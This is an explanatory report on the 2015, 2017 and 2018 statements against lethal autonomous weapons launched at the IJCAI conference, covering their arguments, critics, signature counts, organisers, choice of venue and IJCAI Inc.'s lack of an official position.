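# AI researchers' campaigning against autonomous weapons at the IJCAI conference

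## What did AI researchers announce at IJCAI in 2015, 2017 and 2018?

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) is a general AI research conference that has met since 1969. Researchers launched three public statements against autonomous weapons there: an open letter from AI and robotics researchers in Buenos Aires in July 2015, an open letter from company founders in Melbourne in August 2017, and a pledge in Stockholm in July 2018.

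An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped launch the first letter, compares this to a chess program in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. People write the program and start it, but they don't choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before. A remotely piloted drone isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person watches the video link, picks the target and fires. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

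The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, hosted the 2015 letter and organised the 2018 pledge. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. It had 54 member groups from 25 countries when it welcomed the 2015 letter in the Scientific American article *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), has conducted the talks since 2017. CCW members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

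### The 2015 letter

Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, announced the first letter on 28 July 2015. They wanted AI and robotics researchers to sign it and listed everybody else, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky, separately as endorsers. On launch day, The Conversation's *Open letter* reported that the letter urged the United Nations to support a ban. The text, still online as the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), has no addressee and does not contain the words "United Nations".

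The signatories gave an example of what they feared: an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet preset criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and piloted drones. They thought deployment was feasible within years, not decades. They also mentioned the familiar argument over casualties, in which machines spare the owner's soldiers but make it easier to go to war, and then put it to one side. What mattered to them was whether a global AI arms race would start, and their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

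1. If any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons, an arms race is "virtually inevitable".
2. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials. Every significant military power can therefore mass-produce them, and they become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
3. Cheap weapons in large numbers reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords.
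4. Such buyers would find them ideal for assassination, for subduing a population or for killing members of one ethnic group.

So the race would be bad for humanity, and states should prevent it with a ban.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Russell developed six months later in *Robots in war* (2016). He argued there that the Kalashnikov comparison, if anything, understates the danger. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them and something like a nation-state feeds and supplies those soldiers, whereas a few people could buy and program a million autonomous weapons. Russell calls this property scalability, and because of it he classes autonomous weapons with weapons of mass destruction, even though each one may carry only a few grams of explosive.

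The signatories also wrote that most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, don't want to turn their science into weapons. They didn't want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI. They added that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists had supported the bans on space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers.

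The letter's last line calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The terms "offensive" and "meaningful human control" both narrow the ban, but the letter doesn't define either. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition*, Monika Chansoria listed the US Navy's Phalanx gun, Germany's Mantis and Israel's Iron Dome as existing autonomous systems that the ban wouldn't cover because they aren't offensive. Sean Welsh, who declined to sign the letter, pointed out in The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* that the Campaign's own demand didn't exempt defensive weapons. He guessed that campaigners had added the exemption because states had already spent billions on such systems. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Richard Moyes of the campaign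 group Article 36, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*.

### Objections to the 2015 letter

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had been arguing since at least 2013 that autonomous weapons might spare civilians. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that soldiers commit atrocities because of revenge, fear, frustration, poor training or pleasure in killing. He argued that a robot feels no anger and need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it's unsure what it is looking at. If robots could one day follow the laws of war better than people do, using them might be a moral duty, though Arkin didn't think this was close. His counterpoint in Communications of the ACM, *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, limits the weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, in wars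 between states and alongside human soldiers. He preferred a moratorium to a ban until researchers knew whether the humanitarian gain was real.

Russell replied that Arkin holds everything else constant, assuming that robots would fight in the same places, at the same times and against the same people as soldiers would have. He compared this to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they once used spears. He also thought it inconsistent to say that well-trained soldiers break the rules so often that robots would do better, while trusting dictators and terrorists never to set their robots to break them. This seems right as far as it goes, since a weapon that makes fewer mistakes per attack can still kill more civilians if there are many more attacks. But Arkin's restrictions are meant to control that, and they would need some agreement among states to hold, so the two men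 are closer than the words "ban" and "moratorium" suggest.

Two days after the launch, Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once backed the Campaign, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015). Galliott argued that no robot kills without human intervention, because people program it and commanders send it, and that navies already have such weapons. Galliott also argued that the signatories really fear sentient robots, which Galliott said would never exist, and that UN bans don't work, since people still lose legs to recently laid landmines.

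Walsh responded to these points in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly* (2015). He was plainly correct about sentience, which the letter does not mention. He also had decent evidence that bans can work. States have destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since the treaty against them, and blinding lasers were absent from the battlefields of 2015, although China and the United States had both developed them. Walsh argued that stigma limits the use of banned weapons even where states flout the ban.

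Walsh's other two replies are weaker. He answered the claim that people are always involved by citing the Samsung SGR-A1, a sentry gun in the Korean demilitarised zone which, he wrote, has an automatic mode that can identify and kill people up to four kilometres away. But Galliott had already granted that a machine could work without oversight once in use, and his point was about who bears responsibility. Walsh answered the claim that such weapons already exist by saying that Phalanx is defensive and the signatories wanted to ban only offensive weapons. A sentry gun on a border is also defensive, though, at least to the side that put it there, so the ban Walsh was defending may not cover his own best example of a killer robot.

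Paulo Santos, a scientist who signed the letter as a pacifist, wrote in the Bulletin's debate that rereading it had given him second thoughts, because a ban on machine targeting seems to leave indiscriminate killing acceptable as long as a human chooses the target. He agreed with the signatories that the weapons would be cheap, but saw this as a reason against a ban. He argued that any robotics laboratory could, within weeks and with modest funding, build a crude machine that tracks and shoots whatever moves, so a ban would push the work underground. He preferred case-by-case regulation. The Oxford philosopher Tom Simpson also argued for regulation over a ban, in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*. If the weapons need no special materials, as the second step of the arms-race argument holds, inspectors have little to look for and a ban is hard to verify. The letter does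 not address this problem.

The most detailed criticism came from the AI researchers Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Catherine Tessier and the philosopher Thomas Powers, who went through the letter line by line in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018). They thought its central term, "autonomous", was unclear because it can describe a machine that reacts to a preset signal, a missile that steers itself towards a known signature, or a system that searches an area for targets. They traced the letter's definition to a 2012 US Defense Department directive and complained that the signatories had left out parts of it, including the words "once activated" and the mention of systems that a human supervises and can override. They also found that the letter used "AI weapon" and "autonomous weapon" as synonyms, although a weapon can have either property without the other.

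In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Russell later told a parliamentary committee that Britain defined "autonomous weapon" so strictly that by renouncing such weapons it gave up only things that might never exist. Signatories of the 2015 letter didn't all interpret its terms the same way. One of them, answering a critic in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, took "beyond meaningful human control" to cover AI systems of greater than human intelligence that try to outwit each other, whereas Walsh was worried about stupid AI systems.

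Ganascia and colleagues' other points vary in strength. They saw a tension between an arms race led by great powers, which suggests expensive research, and weapons cheap enough for warlords. But a technology can be expensive to invent and cheap to copy, as they partly conceded. Their historical argument was stronger. Chemists, many of them German and French, developed the gases of the First World War, physicists joined nuclear weapons work in large numbers, and the push to ban chemical weapons came more from public horror than from scientists. This weakens the letter's flattering comparison of AI researchers with other scientists, though the signatories had written only that scientists supported the treaties, not that they started them. Ganascia and colleagues also called the ban redundant because the Pentagon had already adopted a ten-year moratorium. Even on that reading of the Pentagon's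 directive, one country's revocable policy is no substitute for a treaty. Finally, they expected technical difficulties to delay autonomous weapons, perhaps indefinitely, but events have favoured the letter. Russell cites a 2021 UN report, according to which Turkish-made Kargu drones "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

### The 2017 letter

Walsh released the second letter at the opening of IJCAI in Melbourne on 21 August 2017 (20 August in America). For this letter, the organisers approached the founders of AI and robotics companies, who wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their products into weapons. Unlike the first letter, it was addressed to a specific group, the states taking part in the CCW's new expert group. A coordinator of the Campaign pointed this out to diplomats at a Geneva event soon afterwards, in remarks published by Human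 Rights Watch (2017).

The press release, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), announced that 116 founders wanted the UN to address lethal autonomous weapons and "ban their use internationally". FLI's Ariel Conn also described a call for a ban in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (2017).

In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders welcome the expert group, offer it technical advice, and regret that the UN had to cancel its first meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions. They ask governments to work hard at "finding means to prevent an arms race", to protect civilians from misuse of the weapons and to avoid their destabilising effects. They warn of war on a larger scale and at speeds beyond human comprehension, of use by despots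 and terrorists, and of weapons being hacked to behave in undesirable ways. Then they implore governments "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter does not use the word "ban", and either a treaty ban or an effective code of conduct would satisfy that plea.

Fortune (2017) called the letter "more circumspect" than the press release. When IEEE Spectrum asked Walsh what the closing plea meant in practice, he said he believed an international ban was "likely the best way" (*Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). Some signatories shared his view. Russell called for a treaty ban in the press release, as did Ryan Gariepy, whose company Clearpath Robotics had previously been the only one to demand a ban. Walsh's web page for the letter, UNSW's *Open Letter to UN*, has a milder headline, in which the companies urge the UN to "act on" the weapons.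 So it's fair to say that the organisers and several signatories wanted a ban, but not that all the founders signed a call for one.

The vaguer wording may have made it easier for companies to sign, though there's no direct evidence of that. Gariepy, the first to sign, saw a practical difficulty with a ban. He told IEEE Spectrum that he hadn't found any technical feature that distinguishes a fully autonomous weapon from a semi-autonomous one and that an outsider could easily check. He suggested auditable fail-safes, which would record who had authorised a system to take lethal action.

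### The 2018 pledge

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI's president, announced the third document in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. Google DeepMind signed it as an organisation, while Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, and a number of Google engineers signed as individuals.

Both letters had asked others to act. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* also calls on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against lethal autonomous weapons, a broader request than a ban. But because such rules don't yet exist, the signatories also promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of the weapons. The pledge doesn't define "support" and has no procedure for checking compliance and no penalty for breaking the promise, so each signatory decides what it requires and whether to keep it.

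The 2015 signatories had hardly touched on morality, but the 2018 pledge begins with the moral argument that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine, because the machine can't bear the blame and perhaps nobody else will. It then makes the practical argument that autonomous weapons remove the risk and difficulty of killing and make the killer hard to trace, which would suit an oppressive government, especially one with good surveillance data. The 2015 letter had compared autonomous weapons to chemical and biological weapons. The pledge instead describes their characteristics as "quite different", since one group acting alone could set off an arms race that the world has no tools to manage. At the launch, though, Tegmark still called AI weapons as "disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons".

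The 2018 pledge replaced the word "offensive" with "lethal". In the press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), Conn explained that the pledge covers neither today's human-controlled drones nor systems that only defend against other weapons, since "lethal" implies killing a person. This distinction is clearer than the one Walsh had to defend in 2015. The pledge covers a sentry gun that shoots people, whichever side of the border it protects, but not a gun that shoots down missiles.

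### How many people signed

Published counts vary considerably, mainly because all three lists stayed open after the launch. Tegmark gave one of the earliest totals for the first letter in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* gives slightly different launch figures for the pledge, and UNA-UK, a British charity that signed the pledge, gives a higher, later figure.

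| Document | Date of count | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | 28 July 2015 | more than 1,000 researchers | The Conversation |
| 2015 letter | 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 researchers, over 11,000 others | Tegmark |
| 2015 letter | January 2016 | over 3,000 researchers, 17,000 others | Russell |
| 2015 letter | 2022 | 4,667 researchers, nearly 27,000 others | Issues in Science and Technology |
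| 2017 letter | 20 August 2017 | 116 founders, 26 countries | Future of Life Institute |
| 2017 letter | later, undated | 137 founders, 28 countries | UNSW |
| 2018 pledge | 18 July 2018 | over 160 organisations, 2,400 individuals | Conn |
| 2018 pledge | July 2018 | 150 companies, more than 2,400 individuals | World Economic Forum |
| 2018 pledge | later, undated | over 230 organisations, over 3,000 individuals | UNA-UK |

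Totals for the 2015 letter depend not only on when they were counted but also on whether they include the endorsers, because researchers have only ever made up about one in seven of the names. The 2017 press release obscures this. It says that more than 1,000 AI researchers released the first letter and that its signatories had since "grown to over 20,000", which makes it sound as if the number of researchers had grown twentyfold. A copy of the letter from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), with about that many names, lists 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others.

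FLI's page for the 2017 letter shows 110 signatures, fewer than the 116 founders at the launch, because each entry counts as one signature and many entries cover several founders of one company. The list includes 137 people, which matches Walsh's later figure. The two extra countries are Latvia and New Zealand.

The figures of 150 and 160 for organisations that signed the pledge are probably rounded counts taken at slightly different times, and WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* gives more than 170. "Companies" is a loose word for these signatories, which now include Google DeepMind, University College London, the California Transhumanist Party and the Sisters of St. Francis.

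## Why were all three launched at IJCAI?

No organiser seems to have explained publicly why they chose IJCAI, so any answer is an inference from who took part and when. The most likely reasons are that Russell and Walsh already knew the conference well, journalists paid attention to it, and the first launch went well enough to repeat. The UN's calendar probably mattered less, though the organisers made good use of it in 2017.

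### From an email to an open letter

In February 2013 Human Rights Watch emailed Russell asking him to support a new campaign against killer robots. Russell recalls being puzzled, although he sat on the organisation's Northern California committee and had worked for more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty. He suggested starting with something smaller, a professional code for computer scientists against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people.

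In August 2013 Russell organised and chaired a panel at IJCAI in Beijing called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?". *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013), an account by one of the speakers, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, doesn't mention autonomous weapons. But when someone in the audience asked what the panel was recommending, Russell, as far as Bryson could remember, wanted AI researchers to get their act together as scientists working on biological weapons had done under Nixon, and to do better than the physicists. He has used this precedent since. American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson in 1966 to warn that biological weapons would become cheap weapons of mass extermination, and Nixon renounced them three years later. So Russell may already have had a scientists' letter in mind as a model.

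Bryson had expected a poor turnout, because the panel was on a Friday afternoon after the last research papers and people might have preferred to see Beijing. But the hall was fuller than for many of the plenary talks. So two years before the first letter, Russell had good reason to think that people at IJCAI cared about what their work might lead to.

In April 2015 he addressed the CCW meeting in Geneva as an invited expert. He had to explain what autonomy means, say whether the weapons were feasible and weigh their pros and cons. Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates spoke of the weapons as 20 to 30 years away, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". He doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrusted each other's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest, arguing that scalable weapons would make the great powers less safe too.

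A member of the Campaign who covered the meeting for The New Atlantis (2015) was pleased that the UN had found better technical speakers than the year before. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela also liked Russell's talk, but the Americans and British, whose support a treaty needed, did not. The Campaign member concluded that treaty supporters in AI "would need more than PowerPoint presentations to win this argument". Russell also made his case to fellow scientists that year in Nature, in *Take a stand on AI weapons* (Russell, 2015). The open letter followed in July.

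Walsh took a different route. In a 2019 interview carried by the NZ Herald, he said that he began reading about robotic weapons around 2013 and noticed how few of his colleagues were thinking about them. In 2015 he organised a debate at a scientific conference. Not long afterwards, Tegmark asked him to help circulate a letter, and he did so at "the next big AI conference". Four years later he gave different dates. Walsh, in *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, told a House of Lords inquiry that he had organised debates at AAAI and IJCAI "in 2013 and 2014". (AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is a membership society with its own yearly conference.)

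The documents favour the 2019 version. *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Koenig, Bonet and colleagues, 2015) records a debate on autonomous weapons in Austin in January 2015. IJCAI still met every second year, so there was no 2014 conference, and the event that Bryson describes at the 2013 meeting was Russell's. Walsh may have organised something in Beijing as well. Koenig and colleagues don't name the organiser of the Austin debate, so the only evidence for Walsh's part in it is his own account. His memory for figures isn't perfect. He recalled more than 5,000 signatures by the end of the 2015 conference, which matches neither Tegmark's count of researchers on the second day nor Tegmark's total.

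In Austin, Arkin debated Stephen Goose, head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, with the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich as moderator. Goose (2015), in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reassure the audience about their work. He wanted to ban research only if its results could have no use outside fully autonomous weapons, or if the researchers explicitly intended them for such weapons. He pointed out that more than 270 scientists had already signed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's statement supporting a ban, and invited his listeners to sign too. He also asked for a statement from AAAI itself, which he thought would be "extremely influential".

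Six months later he got a letter with many more names, but from individuals and not from a society. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *2015* (2015), a review of the year, Goose's speech and similar talks at Davos and at a meeting of AI researchers in Puerto Rico "helped pave the way" for the letter. The Campaign had an obvious interest in taking some credit, but its account fits the order of events Walsh remembered, in which the debate came first, then Tegmark's request and then the letter.

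### Who did what

Accounts of how the 2015 letter began don't quite agree. An NPR story from launch day, carried by GBH (2015), calls it Russell's idea, and Russell later listed "initiating a petition" among his efforts. Walsh remembered Tegmark approaching him. Walsh wrote in August 2015 that he helped "instigate" the letter, and his university, UNSW, wrote that October that he had helped draft it. VICE's *Australia's Leading AI Expert Is Worried the Army Is Creating a Terminator* (2017) called him the author, but when the interviewer asked why he wrote it, he replied that he and his colleagues had been talking about the issue.

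Most of this can be true at once. Russell could have had the idea and taken it to FLI, and Tegmark could then have brought in Walsh, who worked on the text. Russell's claim to the idea has the best support, although NPR interviewed him for its story, so both sources for the claim may be Russell himself. The accounts of the drafting are harder to reconcile, because a person who agrees to circulate a letter has usually received a finished one. Perhaps Tegmark sent a draft to Walsh, who suggested changes.

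There is less doubt about who did the practical work. Russell and Walsh announced the letter at a press conference, and Tegmark wrote that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had "helped organize" it. FLI verified the signatures, and its page for the letter lists Walsh as the contact for journalists and Tegmark for administrative questions.

The 2017 letter was much more Walsh's project. Conn credits him with organising and announcing it, UNSW issued the press release, and companies that wanted to join wrote to Walsh's university address. Russell signed as founder of the company Bayesian Logic and supplied a quotation. In 2018 FLI organised the pledge and Tegmark announced it. In his evidence to the Lords, Walsh lists his part in both letters and in a 2018 boycott of the Korean university KAIST, but not in the pledge. A different person or group took the lead each time, so one man's habits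 can't explain why all three were launched at IJCAI.

### Possible reasons for the venue

One explanation is that the organisers were insiders. Russell had won IJCAI's Computers and Thought Award in 1995 and had filled a hall there in 2013. The copy of the 2015 letter kept by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lists Francesca Rossi, IJCAI's president, as a signatory. In 2017 Walsh sat on the conference committee, and the letter had press arrangements that an outsider would have struggled to make. The press release, reproduced in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2017), invited reporters to ask about the letter at IJCAI's opening news conference and told them to get their press passes from IJCAI's executive secretary.

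This explanation fits 2018 less well, because Tegmark, who announced the pledge, is a physicist and not one of the AI researchers who run the conference. He announced it on 18 July, but IJCAI (2018) scheduled its media briefings in Stockholm for 16 and 19 July, so FLI apparently had no official slot.

The conference also brought together about 2,000 researchers who might sign, but the organisers had collected most of the launch-day names beforehand. The number of researchers who had signed the first letter rose to 2,700 by mid-August. Some of the new signatories probably heard about it in Buenos Aires, though others will have read about it in the news. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) may have had the pledge ready and held back the announcement for the Stockholm conference, since its list of open letters dates the pledge to 6 June 2018, six weeks earlier. But FLI's dates are unreliable.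 Its page for the 2015 letter is dated February 2016.

Press coverage is a better reason for choosing IJCAI than signatures. The Campaign counted more than 1,800 articles about the first letter. The AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati, who spoke on a panel at the same conference, complained in *Don't think of a Killer Robot* (2015) that coverage of AI around that year's IJCAI had been about autonomous weapons, which is good evidence that the venue attracted reporters. The venue also made the story more newsworthy, because plenty of people already disliked killer robots and the news was that people at the leading AI conference did too.

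The UN's calendar may have mattered. IJCAI meets in July or August, whereas the CCW's main meetings in these years were mostly in spring and late autumn. The table compares the dates of the launches, and of the 2016 conference, with those of the nearest CCW meetings. The dates come from the Campaign's review of 2015, the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) and Digital Watch's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

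| IJCAI | Launch | Nearest CCW meeting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires, 2015 | 28 July | Informal expert meeting, April 2015 | About three months after the meeting |
| New York, 2016 | None known | Informal expert meeting, April 2016 | Conference began twelve weeks after the meeting |
| Melbourne, 2017 | 21 August | First GGE session, due 21–25 August 2017 but cancelled | Same day |
| Stockholm, 2018 | 18 July | GGE session, 27–31 August 2018 | Nearly six weeks before the meeting |

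Only the 2017 launch fell close to a planned CCW session, and that was largely luck. In December 2016 states had planned the expert group's first session for April 2017, with 21–25 August as a fallback if the money hadn't arrived by 1 March. IJCAI had been advertising its Melbourne meeting since at least July 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) reports that on 30 May 2017 the British ambassador Matthew Rowland, who was to preside over that year's CCW meeting, announced that the August session had been cancelled for lack of funds. The Campaign blamed several states that hadn't paid their dues, "most notably Brazil", in the words of the Arms Control Association's *Money Woes Curtail 'Killer Robot' Talks* (2017).

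Walsh therefore had twelve weeks' notice that no diplomats would be meeting on launch day. If Geneva had been his main consideration, he could have waited for the next session in November. The campaign film *Slaughterbots* premiered at the CCW instead. Walsh kept the conference date and mentioned the cancellation in his publicity, telling FLI that "sadly, the UN didn't begin today its formal deliberations". He may have first planned the letter to coincide with both the conference and the UN meeting, which would give the UN a bigger role, but there is no public record of when he started.

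There is more direct evidence that the organisers returned to IJCAI because the first launch seemed to have worked. In the 2017 press release, Walsh recalled that "two years ago at this same conference" he and others had released a letter, which he believed had helped to start formal talks at the UN. He hoped the new one would add urgency. No other published remark by an organiser comes as close to explaining the choice of venue. When VICE asked him that year whether anything had come of the first letter, he answered that he had now received three invitations to speak at the UN. Walsh only had to believe that the letter had worked, whether or not it deserved so much credit. The argument for 2018 is less direct, but FLI had hosted the first letter and published the second, so it had seen what a launch at IJCAI could do.

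### IJCAI 2016 and the years after 2018

These explanations don't account for the lack of a launch in New York in July 2016. The conference programme, IJCAI's *25th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists Russell on the advisory board and Walsh as an area chair and the contact for its mentoring lunches. The first letter had succeeded only a year earlier. In December, states would decide whether to replace their informal meetings with a formal expert group, a bigger decision than any pending in July 2015.

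Yet no comparable launch is known. The conference website advertised panels on "human-aware" AI and on a series of White House workshops. CIO's *How 'human-aware' AI could save us from the robopocalypse* quoted Barbara Grosz, a signatory of the 2015 letter, on the need to design systems that work well with people. FLI did help pay for a workshop just before the main conference, the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The workshop's description began with military drones that decide when to attack people. Walsh spoke there, but about why the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, may never be near.

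Kambhampati, the programme chair for 2016, may be part of the reason there was no launch that year. He said that he and his colleagues had deliberately chosen a theme that would highlight the positive side of AI over one about stopping its risks. But a conference theme can't prevent two well-known researchers from calling a press conference. The campaigners hadn't lost interest either. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) reported that Russell had argued against the weapons at Davos that January.

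A simpler explanation for the lack of a launch in 2016 is that the campaigners had nothing new to announce. The 2015 letter was still collecting signatures, and a second letter from the same researchers would hardly have been news. The 2017 letter was new because it came from company founders, and the 2018 pledge was new because organisations made promises about their own conduct. The idea that campaigners used IJCAI when they had something new to announce is also an inference, but it fits all four years.

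No comparable launch at a later IJCAI is known either, but this is weaker evidence because a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The later efforts that can be traced took place elsewhere. Walsh spoke at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2019 and gave his evidence to the Lords in 2023. Late in 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. Russell recalls that they considered a limited ban that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload to rule out small antipersonnel weapons. In March 2023 FLI published a letter on its own website asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. The letter has since gathered nearly 32,000 signatures.

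## Did IJCAI itself take a position?

IJCAI Inc., the organisation that runs the conference, doesn't seem to have taken a public position on autonomous weapons. The phrase "released at IJCAI" is easily misread as meaning that the organisation released the document. Campaigners can announce a document at the conference, IJCAI's officers can sign it as individuals, and societies that help to run the conference can sign it too, all without IJCAI Inc. formally adopting it.

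| Tie to IJCAI | 2015 letter | 2017 letter | 2018 pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at the conference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sitting trustees known to have signed | Francesca Rossi (president), Toby Walsh | None | Thomas Eiter |
| Co-organising societies that signed | None (individuals only) | None (company founders only) | EurAI, Swedish AI Society |
| Adoption by IJCAI Inc. | None known | None known | None known |

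### How IJCAI Inc. is governed

IJCAI describes itself as a non-profit corporation founded in California in 1969 for scientific and educational purposes. It hosts the editorial operations of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and sponsors each conference jointly with one or more AI societies from the host country. A board of trustees governs it, and a secretariat runs its operations.

People join IJCAI's board by organising conferences. In about 2015 it had ten trustees, two for each conference from 2011 to 2017, and all of them had chaired, or were due to chair, a conference or its programme. The ten people listed in IJCAI's *Current Trustees* have similar backgrounds, and most serve for about five years. Former trustees can stay on as members of an Executive Committee, which in about 2015 included seventeen of them, one of whom had left the board in 1981.

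Researchers who attend the conference don't appear to have a vote. IJCAI's description of itself mentions no individual members. In 2015, IJCAI called two incoming trustees "trustees elect", so they are presumably elected, but probably by the people already in charge. AAAI's bylaws, by contrast, let members nominate candidates for office and approve amendments.

IJCAI Inc. may also have national AI societies as members. In its *Articles of Incorporation of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence*, JSAI calls itself a "key member" of IJCAI and says that more than 30 countries have joined. This could just mean that JSAI takes part in the conference. IJCAI doesn't mention national societies having a formal say when it describes who governs the organisation.

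### Who signed, and in what capacity

Of the IJCAI officers' signatures, that of Rossi, then president of its board, looks most like an endorsement by the organisation. The copy of the 2015 letter kept by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lists her as "IJCAI President", but also as a professor, a member of an AAAI ethics committee and a member of another society. These affiliations serve to identify her. The same list includes a design lead at IBM Watson, whose entry nobody would take to mean that IBM wanted a ban.

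Still, signatories' titles helped the campaign. The day after the launch, Tegmark announced that 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations had signed, and he named IJCAI among those organisations. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist, signed as a former chair of IJCAI's trustees and was still on its Executive Committee. Some signatories had IJCAI connections that they didn't mention. Martha Pollack signed as a past president of AAAI, and the copy of the letter in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists Nils Nilsson the same way. Both had once been IJCAI trustees. Walsh, a trustee until 2015, was on IJCAI's board when he helped to announce the first letter.

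Only individuals signed the two letters, so IJCAI Inc.'s absence from both lists is weak evidence of its position. The pledge is better evidence because organisations could sign it. Conn (2018), in *About the LAWS Pledge*, names the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI) and the Swedish AI Society as signatories and says both were organisers of that year's IJCAI. The Future of Life Institute also lists the Italian, Canadian, Polish and Portuguese AI societies and the AI section of Germany's informatics society. Neither IJCAI nor AAAI is on the list.

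Two of the bodies behind the Stockholm conference signed the pledge but IJCAI Inc. did not, though its leaders were not all hostile to the pledge. According to IJCAI's *Other Former Officers*, Eiter was a trustee from 2016 to 2021, and he signed without mentioning the post. Ramon López de Mántaras signed as "Past President of IJCAI". Three other former trustees, Wolfgang Bibel, Alan Bundy and Alan Mackworth, also signed, as did Kate Larson, who joined the board in 2021 and is now its president. There is no public record of whether the board discussed signing.

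A search of IJCAI's website, the press releases for the 2017 letter and the 2018 pledge, and the wider web found no separate IJCAI statement on weapons. The closest to one is IJCAI's code of ethics, adapted from guidelines for a 2023 computer vision conference. IJCAI asks authors to consider whether their work "can directly facilitate injury to living beings" and to discuss any direct potential for harm and how to reduce it. Reviewers can refer a worrying paper to an ethics committee, and the programme chair can reject it, though IJCAI expects this only in exceptional cases. The code doesn't mention weapons or contain any request to governments.

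IJCAI Inc. seems to be just as quiet on other political matters. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several neighbouring organisations issued statements. The international association for AI and law, IAAIL (2022), said it was shocked by the invasion and expressed solidarity with Ukrainians. Park, Billard and fellow officers of the robotics society of the engineers' association IEEE called the invasion a violation of global norms in a letter to members, *Statement about the Invasion of Ukraine*. In their *Joint General and Program chairs statement about the invasion of Ukraine*, the chairs of the computer vision conference ECCV urged governments to protect Ukrainian lives. No similar statement by IJCAI Inc. turned up. When some authors had difficulty getting Canadian visas for its 2025 meeting in Montreal, IJCAI arranged a satellite event in Guangzhou, China. This helped at least some authors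 without IJCAI having to criticise anyone's visa policy.

### The panel "Who speaks for AI?"

On the afternoon of 29 July 2015, the day after the first letter came out, the conference held a panel on whether anyone could speak for the field. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, chaired both the panel and that year's conference. The programme in IJCAI's *Who speaks for AI?* (2015) lists Grosz, Rossi, Russell, Maria Gini and Manuela Veloso as panellists. Kambhampati also spoke.

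According to the programme, AI had too many uncoordinated societies and conferences, and nobody with the authority to answer ill-informed claims in the press. The panel was to discuss whether IJCAI and the machine learning conference NIPS could become companion events, what kind of professional organisation would suit the field, and whether it should issue press releases. Another topic was what researchers and their associations should tell the public about AI's benefits and possible existential risks. The programme didn't mention weapons, so the letter probably gave the panel a test case that its planners hadn't expected.

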